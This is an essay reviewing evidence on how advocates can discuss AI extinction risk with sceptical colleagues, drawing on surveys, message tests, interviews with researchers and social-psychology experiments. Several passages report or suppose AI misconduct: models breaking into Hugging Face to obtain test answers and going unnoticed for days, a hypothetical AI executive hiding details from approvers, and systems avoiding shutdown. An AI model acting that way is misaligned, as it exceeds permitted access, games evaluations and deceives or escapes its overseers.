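The answer options were also coarse. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the analysis treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. If a third of the audience moved up one range in the middle of the scale, that would be enough to produce the average rise of 6 points.

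Two people account for the fall among the experts. None of the ten went up, which is more interesting but could also easily be chance. If experts went up as often as people who knew "a great deal" (22% of the time), there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

The pattern among everyone else is stronger. Newcomers had given much the same estimates as the others before the talk, so they didn't move more just because they had started lower. But the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the talk. People who had learned a lot from it may have decided that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

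Soares and Kestin, the two people on stage, also analysed the results and wrote the paper. They acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They also take the audience's growing confidence in their answers as a sign that audience members had really updated their beliefs. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. But people who become surer of their answer to a hard question after one hour, mostly with one speaker, may have been persuaded without learning enough to judge, and the next good speaker might persuade them of the opposite.

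### Naming extinction or starting closer to home

Soares thinks many advocates fail because they are too timid to say what they believe. In MIRI's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied by describing a fear that superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

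He also argues that people doubt a grave warning when it comes with a mild request. When friends of his were drafting SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed, he advised them to say outright that AI could cause extinction. The bill more or less required companies to submit annual safety reports. Soares thinks politicians reasonably doubted that anyone who expected the end of the world would ask for so little, and so took the bill for ordinary business regulation. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that both explanations fit what happened.

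His main evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections thought the subject important. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. People in AI are the closest match to an advocate's colleagues at a lab, so the book's reception is weakest as evidence about the people the advocate would most like to persuade.

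*On presenting the case for AI risk* (Englander, 2022) recommends nearly the reverse. Aryeh Englander, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, mostly talks to engineers who build systems for the military, space exploration and public health. He starts with problems they already face. One is specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated objective in a way nobody wanted. Others are poor testing, attacks by adversaries, and competitors who cut corners to keep up with each other. He mentions only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

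Englander recalls almost no resistance, except when he opened with long-term risks or when listeners recognised the argument and dismissed it as science fiction. Listeners often reached the long-term danger before he did, and when he offered a reassuring counterargument, they rebutted it themselves. This is one man's memory of his own conversations, and his listeners work in fields where nobody will deploy an unreliable system. He also mainly wanted them to do more about today's safety problems, so they could agree with him without giving up much.

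Readers of Englander's post raised two good objections. One had used the same approach and found that people readily agreed but then carried on as before. Englander replied that he had seen some people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects. Another reader pointed out that a young technology always has faults, and asked why engineers wouldn't fix these long before they could kill everyone. An advocate who begins with today's failures still has to answer this second objection, which means talking about systems that pursue goals of their own.

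The best test of the concrete approach comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

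Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The results are therefore less uniform than the paper's abstract, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method can only rank messages against each other, so a person willing to sign petitions on all six themes would still have to put one of them last. It also measured what people said they would do, and did not track whether their beliefs about extinction changed. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could skew the result. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which was neutral without it.

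Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about extinction because they avoid thinking about death. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI, and their own results fit it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The theme of children also brought death to mind, because people thought of teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which explains the ranking better.

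They single out the title of Soares's book as the kind of message most people will dismiss. The Harvard audience did not dismiss it, but they had chosen to come. A message that wins signatures also may not help an advocate at work. A colleague moved by the threat to jobs may support retraining but have no interest in stricter tests for loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules, such as independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks, though they say this won't happen automatically. If a colleague finds out that an advocate who talks about jobs is privately worried about extinction, the advocate may also face the suspicion that Soares describes.

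Campaigners' advice tends to combine the two approaches. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends beginning with what AI can do today, and the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends shared values, plain speech and staying "grounded in reality". Linch's *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) complains that the usual arguments are full of jargon and sound like science fiction, though by 2026 they no longer need to.

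The choice is less stark now than when Soares and Englander wrote, because the Hugging Face break-in is a present failure that is also about control. An advocate could tell an engineer that the models broke into another company to get test answers without being told to. The advocate could then say that a much more capable system might do the same to avoid being switched off, and that this could end in human extinction, while making clear that this is a prediction. The engineer would then hear the worst fear stated openly and be able to distinguish it from what has already happened.

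### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Some colleagues will object that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

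That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't address the workplace version of the objection, that a team has limited hours, because reading a headline takes almost no time. The Seismic Foundation's ranking doesn't help either, because making people choose between messages can't show whether caring about one makes them care less about another.

An advocate can answer the objection better by proposing a measure that addresses both present harms and future risks. Restricting which systems an AI agent can reach, for example, protects customers' data today and would also limit a system that tried to escape control. If the proposal would take staff away from work on bias, the colleague has a point, and the experiments don't refute it.

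### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have changed their minds about AI risk, and both did so after seeing what the systems could do. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, but no longer thought so. GPT-4 knew far more than any one person with far fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested to him that machines might learn better than brains. He also reasoned that many copies of a digital model can instantly share whatever one of them learns, while people cannot.

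Hinton was therefore persuaded by an argument that started from a working system. Bengio had already read the argument in Russell's book, but he changed direction only after ChatGPT appeared. The book may still have helped him interpret what he saw. Yann LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded of the danger.

In both accounts, the new systems mainly changed how soon the two men expected human-level AI. A colleague who thinks the danger is a century away might respond to the same evidence, and spending an afternoon watching a current model do part of their own job may persuade them more than an essay would. A colleague who accepts that AI will be powerful but can't see why it would turn on people needs evidence about how AI behaves, as the sceptical forecasters did. Showing them a more capable model won't address that doubt, and may only make them more enthusiastic.

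Some disagreements can't be settled by evidence of either kind. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, classifies the premises in debates about AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral. If a colleague says that "AGI" is meaningless, the objection is definitional, and the advocate can drop the term and describe what the system would do. A colleague who thinks a chance of curing cancer justifies a 1% risk of catastrophe may accept every fact and every step in the argument. Demonstrating what AI can do will then help little, because the advocate has to discuss who should be allowed to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

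## Holding the conversation

A first conversation about AI risk can follow seven steps. The advocate asks whether the colleague would like to talk about it, asks what they think, and looks for a premise they disagree on. The advocate then makes one claim about that premise, invites an objection, says what would change their own mind, and stops. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of it, mostly on Americans discussing politics with strangers. In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoc at Stanford, held similar conversations with 97 AI researchers.

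### Asking permission

People expect disagreements to go worse than they do. In *Misplaced Divides?*, Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024) had 198 people talk in pairs for ten minutes in a Chicago laboratory about a subject such as abortion, climate change or belief in God. Some knew their partner agreed with them, some knew their partner disagreed, and the rest didn't know either way. Everyone predicted how enjoyable, awkward, informative and hostile the conversation would be, and rated it afterwards.

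All three groups were too pessimistic. People who expected agreement rated the conversation 0.65 standard deviations higher than they had predicted, and people who expected disagreement rated it 1.80 higher, a very large gap by the standards of psychology. Afterwards, those who had disagreed rated their conversations about as highly as those who had agreed.

Before pairing participants, however, the researchers asked them which subjects they would refuse to discuss. Ninety-four of the 198 named at least one, and the researchers avoided those subjects. The results therefore come from conversations that both people were willing to have, which is a good reason to ask colleagues before raising AI risk with them. A question such as "Have you got ten minutes for something about AI that's bothering me?" lets a colleague say no.

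The pairs were also strangers talking on camera. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that being watched probably restrains people, and that arguments that come up every day are not always enjoyable. Unlike strangers, colleagues have to keep working together after a bad conversation, and a junior colleague may not feel free to refuse a senior one. In the advocate's favour, colleagues already have their work in common, and Wald et al. think the conversations went well partly because people found more common ground than they expected.

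In another experiment, with 216 people online, some pairs talked while others recorded a statement of their views and watched their partner's. Among people who disagreed, those who talked had a much better experience (by 1.18 standard deviations), although both groups had expected it to go about equally well. Talking also roughly halved people's ratings of how far their partner held false beliefs, from 4.2 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, while watching a recording left the ratings unchanged. An advocate who delivers a ten-minute speech probably loses most of this benefit.

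### Finding the premise

Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers (*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, 2022) are the best evidence on what happens when someone takes researchers through the argument one premise at a time. Gates drew 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and others recommended the remaining five. The paid Zoom interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation asked about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than most.

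Gates first asked what excited and worried them about AI, then whether AI would ever be able to do all human jobs. After that, Gates made two arguments, one about systems that miss their designers' intentions and one about systems that avoid being shut off. Gates illustrated both with an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit and try not to exploit anyone. If people had to approve its plans from a one-page memo, the AI might learn to leave out whatever would make them refuse.

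| Premise | Accepted it at some point | Common objections |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eventually be able to do all human jobs | 73 of 97 | Current progress isn't leading there |
| It will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous | 55 of 97 | Ordinary development will solve this; testing will catch it; humans have the same problem; perfect alignment isn't necessary |
| It will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and this is dangerous | 55 of 97 | Nobody would design its objective that way; people or other AI systems will oversee it |

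These counts are generous because they include anyone who called an argument valid at any point. At some point 58 people called the first argument invalid, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid. At least 15 did the same with the second. Of the 30 who said at some point that AI would never reach this level, nine also estimated when it would. An advocate shouldn't treat a colleague's first answer as a settled position.

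The objections in the table call for different replies. A colleague who says that testing will catch the fault has already accepted that the fault could occur, and needs to hear about the limits of tests rather than another story about a badly chosen goal. Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse, and an advocate might do better to discuss that with them. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so the objection about current progress is probably rarer now.

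Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask about lasting effects, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people were replying to the person who had interviewed them.

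The follow-up question also didn't cover which way their beliefs had changed. About 45% of the people who had called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some of those who reported an effect may have found better reasons for their scepticism.

Interest during the interview was a poor guide to later action. Thirteen people said, with reservations, that they might be interested in alignment research, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did had either said no to working on alignment or given no answer. These numbers are small, but an advocate should not count on a colleague who says "that's really interesting, I'd love to look into it" to follow up.

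A better sign was whether people said at the end that they had changed their mind about something. Those who did were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49, among 50 people). Gates tended not to ask this of people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the correlation is weak evidence about hostile listeners.

### Wording the claim

Once the advocate knows which premise the colleague doubts, one claim about it is enough. If the advocate makes three, the colleague can answer the weakest and feel they have dealt with them all.

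Careful wording has clearer benefits for the relationship than for persuasion. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to recognise language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view, and applied it to government executives discussing contentious policies. Others saw the executives who scored as more receptive as better teammates and advisers. The executives' own views of their receptiveness did not predict how others saw them, so an advocate who feels open-minded may not sound open-minded.

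The researchers also studied Wikipedia editors, who have to write articles together even when they disagree. Editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a discussion were less likely to receive personal attacks from those who disagreed with them. This is only a correlation, and the receptive editors may have been in milder disputes. But in an experiment, the researchers gave some writers a "recipe" for receptive language. Readers were keener to work with those writers in future and rated their messages more persuasive.

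A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, updated the algorithm. The table below shows the weight it gives to various kinds of wording.

| Wording | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with part of what someone said | "I agree", "you are right" | +0.26 |
| Acknowledging their view | "I understand", "I see your point" | +0.26 |
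| Hedging, or marking something as an opinion | "maybe", "I think" | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| Giving reasons | "because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Disagreeing openly | "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| Minimising | "just", "only", "simply" | −0.05 |
| Negation | "would not", "never" | −0.07 |

Agreement and acknowledgement have more than five times the weight of hedging in how receptive someone sounds. An advocate who thinks the danger is grave can therefore say so plainly and still sound receptive, if they first show that they understood the colleague's point. Open disagreement has less weight than a habit of saying "no", "can't" and "never", though people rarely disagree that openly. Minson (2026), in *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, notes that some features hardly matter because they seldom come up in natural conversation.

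People who try to sound receptive without knowing any of this tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said, according to Harvard Kennedy School slides on the research. "Thank you for sharing your perspective" is polite, but it doesn't show that the speaker listened.

The follow-up found that training one person in receptive language made their political opponent use more of it too, which is some evidence against the worry that a stubborn colleague will take advantage of the courtesy. These were written exchanges in which people could take their time, so the result may apply better to email or Slack than to an argument in a corridor.

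Readers can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. In experiments on COVID-19 vaccines, Minson's team trained some vaccine supporters in receptive language and asked others to be as persuasive as possible in their own way. Opponents found the trained supporters more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more willing to talk to them again. But according to Civic Science Fellows, the team never managed to show that receptive language got more people vaccinated. Minson was not surprised, because "nobody's casually vaccine-hesitant" and participants had only a few minutes with a stranger online. Willingness to talk again matters more between colleagues, who have many more chances to talk than strangers do.

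### Telling a story

The best evidence that a short conversation can change minds for months comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners go door to door, listen without judging and swap personal stories with voters. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman tested its effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants in Tennessee and California, where canvassers reached 2,374 people (*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, 2019).

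In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They corrected misconceptions and argued their case only after that. A second group of voters got the same conversation without the stories, and a third group talked briefly about an unrelated subject.

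The full version shifted attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in surveys over about four and a half months, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Without the stories, the shift was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Conversations with stories also took longer, 11 minutes rather than 5, but Kalla and Broockman found no sign in a later experiment that longer conversations worked better. When canvassers tried the method by phone, on attitudes to transgender people, the effect was 0.04.

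An advocate has reasons not to expect even that much. The canvassers were new to this kind of conversation, but their organisations spent about two months preparing, much of it testing versions of the script. The receptiveness researchers complain that nobody knows exactly what the canvassers said, or whether ordinary people could do the same.

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later tested different kinds of story separately and found support for "perspective-getting", hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. Nobody can describe having lived through human extinction, but an advocate could describe how they came to worry about it, or ask an engineer about a time when a system followed instructions but didn't do what the engineer wanted. Nobody has tested whether either approach changes people's views of AI.

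Stories can also make it harder to discover that the storyteller is wrong. Kalla and Broockman chose them partly because people find a story harder to argue with than a claim, and listen to it less critically. That helps a campaigner who is sure of the cause, but an advocate who wants to find out whether a colleague has a good objection should follow the story with a claim the colleague can dispute.

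### Hearing the objection, and stopping

In a 2024 post called *AI Safety*, a sceptic described a conversation about AI risk with Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two AI safety researchers and activists. Ladish and Tyre had publicly asked for sceptics willing to talk for 30 to 60 minutes. The sceptic thought the format was great. Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments, listened to the replies and seemed most interested in which premises sounded plausible to someone who had not thought deeply about them.

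The writer had good objections. One was that AI systems working together to improve themselves would run into the same friction as human organisations, although shared memory and faster communication might reduce it. Another was that a system can't improve without some reliable signal that it is getting better, and some of that signal has to come slowly from the real world. For example, an AI could learn from talking to people on Zoom, but only as fast as people talk.

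Both objections concern rapid self-improvement, so a person could accept them and still worry about losing control of AI more gradually. The writer also complained more broadly that few questions about existential risk have answers anyone can check in advance, and that people are bad at forecasting. An advocate can't fully answer this, but could reasonably reply that the same uncertainty makes confident reassurance as hard to justify as confident alarm.

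The writer was still a sceptic after the call, but had asked Ladish and Tyre for things to read. The writer later worked through an introduction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, calling it even-handed but disputing two of its claims. Anyone who volunteers for such a call is already curious, so most colleagues won't follow up as much.

No experiment described here tests whether it helps an advocate to say what would change their own mind. The main reason to do it is fairness, since the advocate is asking the colleague to consider being wrong. Thinking of an answer beforehand is also a useful check, because an advocate who can't name any evidence that would make them less worried isn't ready to ask a colleague to be open to evidence.

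Advice to stop is easier to support with evidence. When Wald and colleagues let disagreeing pairs talk for as long as they liked, the conversations averaged about ten minutes. Pressing on after that risks reactance, the resistance people feel when someone pushes them towards a belief.

A pleasant conversation can also leave the advocate thinking it achieved more than it did. After pairs who disagreed had talked, Wald and colleagues asked each person where their partner now stood. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 5 (the strongest form of the partner's original view), people guessed 1.75 on average, but the actual average was 2.84. They had also underestimated the strength of their partner's view before talking, but by less. The advocate should therefore ask the colleague whether anything has changed for them, as Gates did, and accept "no" as an answer.

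### What campaigners advise

Campaigners have written guides to these conversations based on experience, but none of those discussed here reports testing its advice. The Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and a forum post called *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* all tell advocates to listen carefully. The experiments on political conversations broadly support that, though they tested listening together with other things.

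The Center for AI Safety also recommends explaining how one came to care about the subject. Studies of deep canvassing give this some support, though they covered other subjects and used trained canvassers. The center suggests using a worry about unemployment to introduce the larger argument, because such worries are often about people losing control over their lives. Nobody has tested this, and it could easily go wrong, because a colleague who is afraid of losing their salary may feel that the advocate has stopped listening and is recasting their worry as a different one.

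ControlAI recommends "bridging" when someone is sceptical, which means acknowledging their point and then steering back to the core message. If someone doubts that the risk is real, it suggests replying that you understand the concern, and then that the heads of AI companies are worried themselves. The receptiveness research supports acknowledging the person's point, but saying that company heads are worried leaves the doubt unanswered. The forum writer instead recommends answering the question the person asked, not a related one that the advocate would prefer. No experiment has compared the two approaches, but an engineer who asks how AI would escape control and gets a quotation from a chief executive will probably notice that the question wasn't answered.

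Expert opinion matters to some listeners. The sceptic who talked to Ladish and Tyre had barely thought about the philosophical questions, and so gave weight to what experts believed. An advocate who quotes Hinton to such a person should mention that LeCun disagrees.

The forum writer also tells advocates not to hedge. This advice conflicts with the research on receptive language less than it seems to, because hedging has little weight in the algorithm and the writer wants advocates to admit when they are unsure. An advocate can follow both sets of advice by saying, "I think this could kill everyone, and I don't know how likely it is."

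A more serious weakness is the forum writer's assumption that an intelligent person who doubts the danger must be missing a fact or inference. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics knew the other side's arguments well and still disagreed. Gates took a different lesson from the interviews, which had revealed gaps in Gates's own understanding, and came to think that established researchers need a real exchange of ideas before they will revise long-held views.

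### A sceptical engineer, twice

Suppose Ruth works at a software company and worries about AI. Owen runs the systems the company's AI agents work on, and he thinks her worry is silly.

In the poor version, Ruth catches Owen as he leaves a meeting and asks whether he realises that AI could kill everyone. Owen says that if one of his agents misbehaves, he revokes its access and it stops. "That's just naive," Ruth says. "It'll be smarter than you. You can't simply switch it off." Owen asks how being smart gets a program past permissions it doesn't have. Ruth says that Geoffrey Hinton is worried, that in any case someone could use AI to make a virus, and that the companies are racing each other. Owen says he has a release to get out.

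Owen asked a good question, and Ruth responded by raising three other subjects. She also never found out that he agreed with half of her argument.

In the better version, Ruth asks Owen whether he has ten minutes. She has been worrying about where AI is going and would like to know what he thinks. Owen says he thinks it's overblown. "Which part?" she asks. "The takeover part," he says. "Models do stupid things, I see it every week. But I can cut one off in under a minute."

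"So you accept that a model might go after something nobody wanted," Ruth says, "but you doubt that we'd fail to stop it?" Owen says that's about right. "I agree that cutting it off works once somebody knows there's a problem," she says, "but I worry that we wouldn't know soon enough. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were loose for days before OpenAI noticed. What am I missing?"

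"It was a test, with some of the safeguards turned down on purpose," Owen says. "When people did notice, they stopped it, and nothing fought back. That's a case for better monitoring, which I'd sign up to tomorrow, but it isn't evidence of extinction risk."

"You're right that nothing resisted being shut down," Ruth says. "I think a much more capable system might, because it couldn't finish its task if we switched it off. But that's a prediction. If far better models reliably let people switch them off, even when they couldn't tell it was a test, I'd worry a lot less. What would make you worry more?" "I'd worry more if a model resisted shutdown in an ordinary deployment, without anyone having set it up to," Owen says. Then he asks whether OpenAI would have noticed sooner with the normal safeguards on.

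Ruth doesn't know. She says so, promises to find out, and lets him get back to his release.

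## How pressing people damages working relationships

In the first version of their conversation, Ruth called Owen naive and he went back to his release. One remark like that rarely ruins a working relationship, but someone who hears it every week may start avoiding the person who says it. Psychologists have tested several explanations for why pressure and moral stands put people off. Most of their experiments used strangers, and none of those described here concerned AI, so an advocate can use them to understand a bad reaction but not to predict how a particular colleague will behave.

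### Orders and shame

People feel reactance when someone seems to be taking a choice away from them. They may get angry, think up counterarguments, or do the opposite to show that they still can. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which pools 33 studies, found that forceful wording went with more reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and that anger went with less persuasion (−0.23). Each correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so forceful wording is one of many reasons a message fails.

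*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the forceful messages used wording such as "must" and "have to", and the milder ones used "could" and "consider". Reactance was again associated with less persuasion, but the link was weak and the results varied widely between studies.

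Researchers ran a much larger test during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 25,718 people in 89 countries. Some read a message about social distancing that gave reasons and left them some choice, others read one that gave orders and relied on shame, and a third group read no message. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports an average defiance score of 2.54 after the supportive message and 2.79 after the shaming one. But people who read no message also averaged 2.79, so the shaming message did not increase defiance on average. Neither message changed how much people intended to keep their distance.

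Those participants read one short, unattributed message. A colleague hears every message from the same person, and may come to associate that person with being told what to do. An advocate can avoid this without playing down the danger. They can say "I think this could kill everyone," an alarming opinion that the listener is free to disagree with, instead of giving an order such as "You can't keep working on this."

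### Feeling judged

People can also resent someone who has said nothing to them, if that person's moral stand seems like a criticism of their own conduct. Disliking or belittling someone for this reason is called do-gooder derogation.

In 2008 the psychologists Monin, Sawyer and Marquez asked students to play detective and pick a burglar from three suspects. The researchers had written the descriptions to point to the only Black man (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). The students then saw a form from a supposed earlier participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. In one version, with 117 men, those who had picked a suspect themselves gave the obedient participant an average score of 1.63 and the rebel 0.53. Men who only observed showed no clear preference. These figures come from Replication Index's critical review of the research,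 *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*.

Monin's team concluded that the rebel made participants feel accused. In their last experiment, the dislike disappeared when participants first wrote about a time they had lived up to an important value, presumably because they felt less need to defend themselves.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts, published in 2015 and 2023. In the first, 75 people online also scored the obedient participant higher than the rebel, 0.98 to 0.27, but a gap that size could be chance in so small a group. Monin objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay in the laboratory with a short online question. Replication Index accepts some of this criticism but also finds the original results suspicious, because so many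 of them only just reached statistical significance.

The dislike is probably real, since a later team found it in a similar task with 186 people, as described below. It is less certain that guilt causes the dislike.

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) looked for the same reaction outside invented laboratory scenarios. They asked 47 students who ate meat for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters on a seven-point scale, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. Students who expected more condescension tended to choose more negative words, with a correlation of −0.52.

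In a second study, 255 students rated vegetarians, some before and some after considering how vegetarians would judge them. Considering this first lowered the ratings, but only by 0.17 points out of seven. The students who did so were also slightly less supportive of eating meat, though this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, an advocate making a moral argument could win some agreement from a colleague while lowering that colleague's opinion of them.

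At a frontier lab, a warning about AI easily sounds like an accusation. If someone says that training more capable models is reckless, the engineer who trains them hears criticism of their own conduct. But the engineer's case differs from that of the students in the line-up experiment, because most people would accept that the line-up was racist once somebody pointed it out. The engineer may sincerely think their work will cure diseases, in which case they are objecting to an accusation they believe is false rather than suppressing guilt.

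### When a moral stand inspires people

Moral stands can also make people more popular. In *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018) told participants about grocery shops that sell food without packaging. They asked half the participants to sign and share a petition for more such shops, which took some effort, and 84% declined. Everyone then read a post by "Tim", who had signed the petition either to protect the environment or to save money.

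People who had just declined to sign liked Tim less when he gave moral reasons (4.41 out of 7) than when he wanted to save money (5.08). They also felt less satisfied with themselves. People who hadn't been asked to sign liked Tim more when he gave moral reasons (5.65, compared with 4.98).

The comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers dropped the 19 people who agreed to sign, but they couldn't identify the people in the other group who would have signed if asked, so that group contained more people inclined to support Tim. The researchers had also told those who declined that Tim, "in contrast to you", had signed. Still, the result fits the idea that people resent a moral stand most when they have just refused to take it themselves.

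An advocate who asks each member of a team to sign a letter and then praises the signers in front of everyone recreates the conditions in which people disliked Tim. Colleagues who have not yet had to choose, such as new staff and people in ordinary firms, may be more receptive. Former teammates find a resignation harder to admire because each of them has, in effect, decided to stay.

### Junior and senior objectors

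Rank also affects how people react to an objection. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which participants rated the warmth of someone who had either objected to a questionable practice or gone along with it. Nearly all the participants had gone along with it themselves.

In the first study, 239 working adults recalled misconduct by a colleague, most often theft, that they had not challenged. They then rated another colleague who either had or had not challenged it. In the second, 186 people did a hiring task rigged in favour of a white man, then read about someone who had refused to do it. In the third, 134 students worked on a business report about rugs that child labourers might have made, and a supposed teammate announced in the group chat that they would not finish their own part. The table shows average warmth on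 a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled misconduct | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Rigged hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Report on rugs | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

In all three experiments, junior people who objected lost more warmth than senior people who did. Among the colleagues participants recalled, seniors who objected gained warmth. Wellman and colleagues explain that people expect leaders to take stands and juniors to carry out instructions, so a junior objector seems to be stepping out of role. The junior penalty in the first experiment is the least certain result, because it is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for how well the two people got on beforehand.

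People who disliked the objector seldom wanted to punish them. In the hiring experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to pressure the objector or be unfriendly to them if they worked together. For juniors, the average rose from 1.42 to 1.85 out of 7, which is still close to "very unlikely".

The students in the third experiment had another reason to be annoyed, because their teammate had just abandoned the report when each member of the best team stood to win $50. One replied that this was "quite selfish", while another wrote, "I deeply respect you". An advocate who raises a concern but still does their share of the work may provoke less anger than one who refuses, though the experiments didn't compare the two. A junior engineer who worries about a training run has more to lose by speaking up than a director does, and might reasonably ask a senior colleague to raise the concern.

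### Bad news

An advocate also brings bad news, and people can dislike someone for that even if the person has judged nobody. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) showed this in eleven experiments. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

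*“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which people imagined waiting for the result of a skin biopsy. When the result was cancer, they thought less of the nurse who told them but not of a second nurse who booked the follow-up appointment. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected or seemed unfair. People also suspected the messenger's motives. Participants who lost a 50-cent bet about a newspaper headline thought the researcher who told them had been hoping they would lose.

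John and colleagues found that disliking someone for delivering bad news is different from disliking them for saying things one disagrees with. A colleague who thinks extinction is impossible hears a warning about it as a strange opinion rather than bad news. The messenger experiments apply to a colleague who half believes the warning and would have preferred not to hear it.

The dislike shrank when people knew that the messenger meant well. An advocate who would be glad to be wrong could therefore say so. If they seem to relish each new incident as proof that they were right, colleagues may reasonably conclude that the advocate was hoping for it.

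### The label "doomer"

"Doomer" is a word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. It is usually dismissive, though some advocates jokingly call themselves doomers. Thomas Dietterich used it in his complaint about the AI Impacts survey. The word can cover both people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who give it a 5% chance. Calling someone a doomer also treats their claim about AI as a sign of their temperament, which makes the claim easier to dismiss.

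Labels like this matter because people avoid causes whose supporters they don't want to resemble. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes 2013 research by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, which found that Americans and Canadians tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, students read about either a feminist who went to rallies or one who held social fundraisers. They then read an article, supposedly by her, about the obstacles women face. Students who thought a rally-goer had written it were less inclined to support women's causes.

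A second experiment, with 140 Americans and an environmentalist, gave much the same result. Participants were put off partly because they didn't want to associate with him. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The studies are also about a stereotype of activists, and Bashir told Lewis, a writer for the University of Toronto, that activists may not really fit it.

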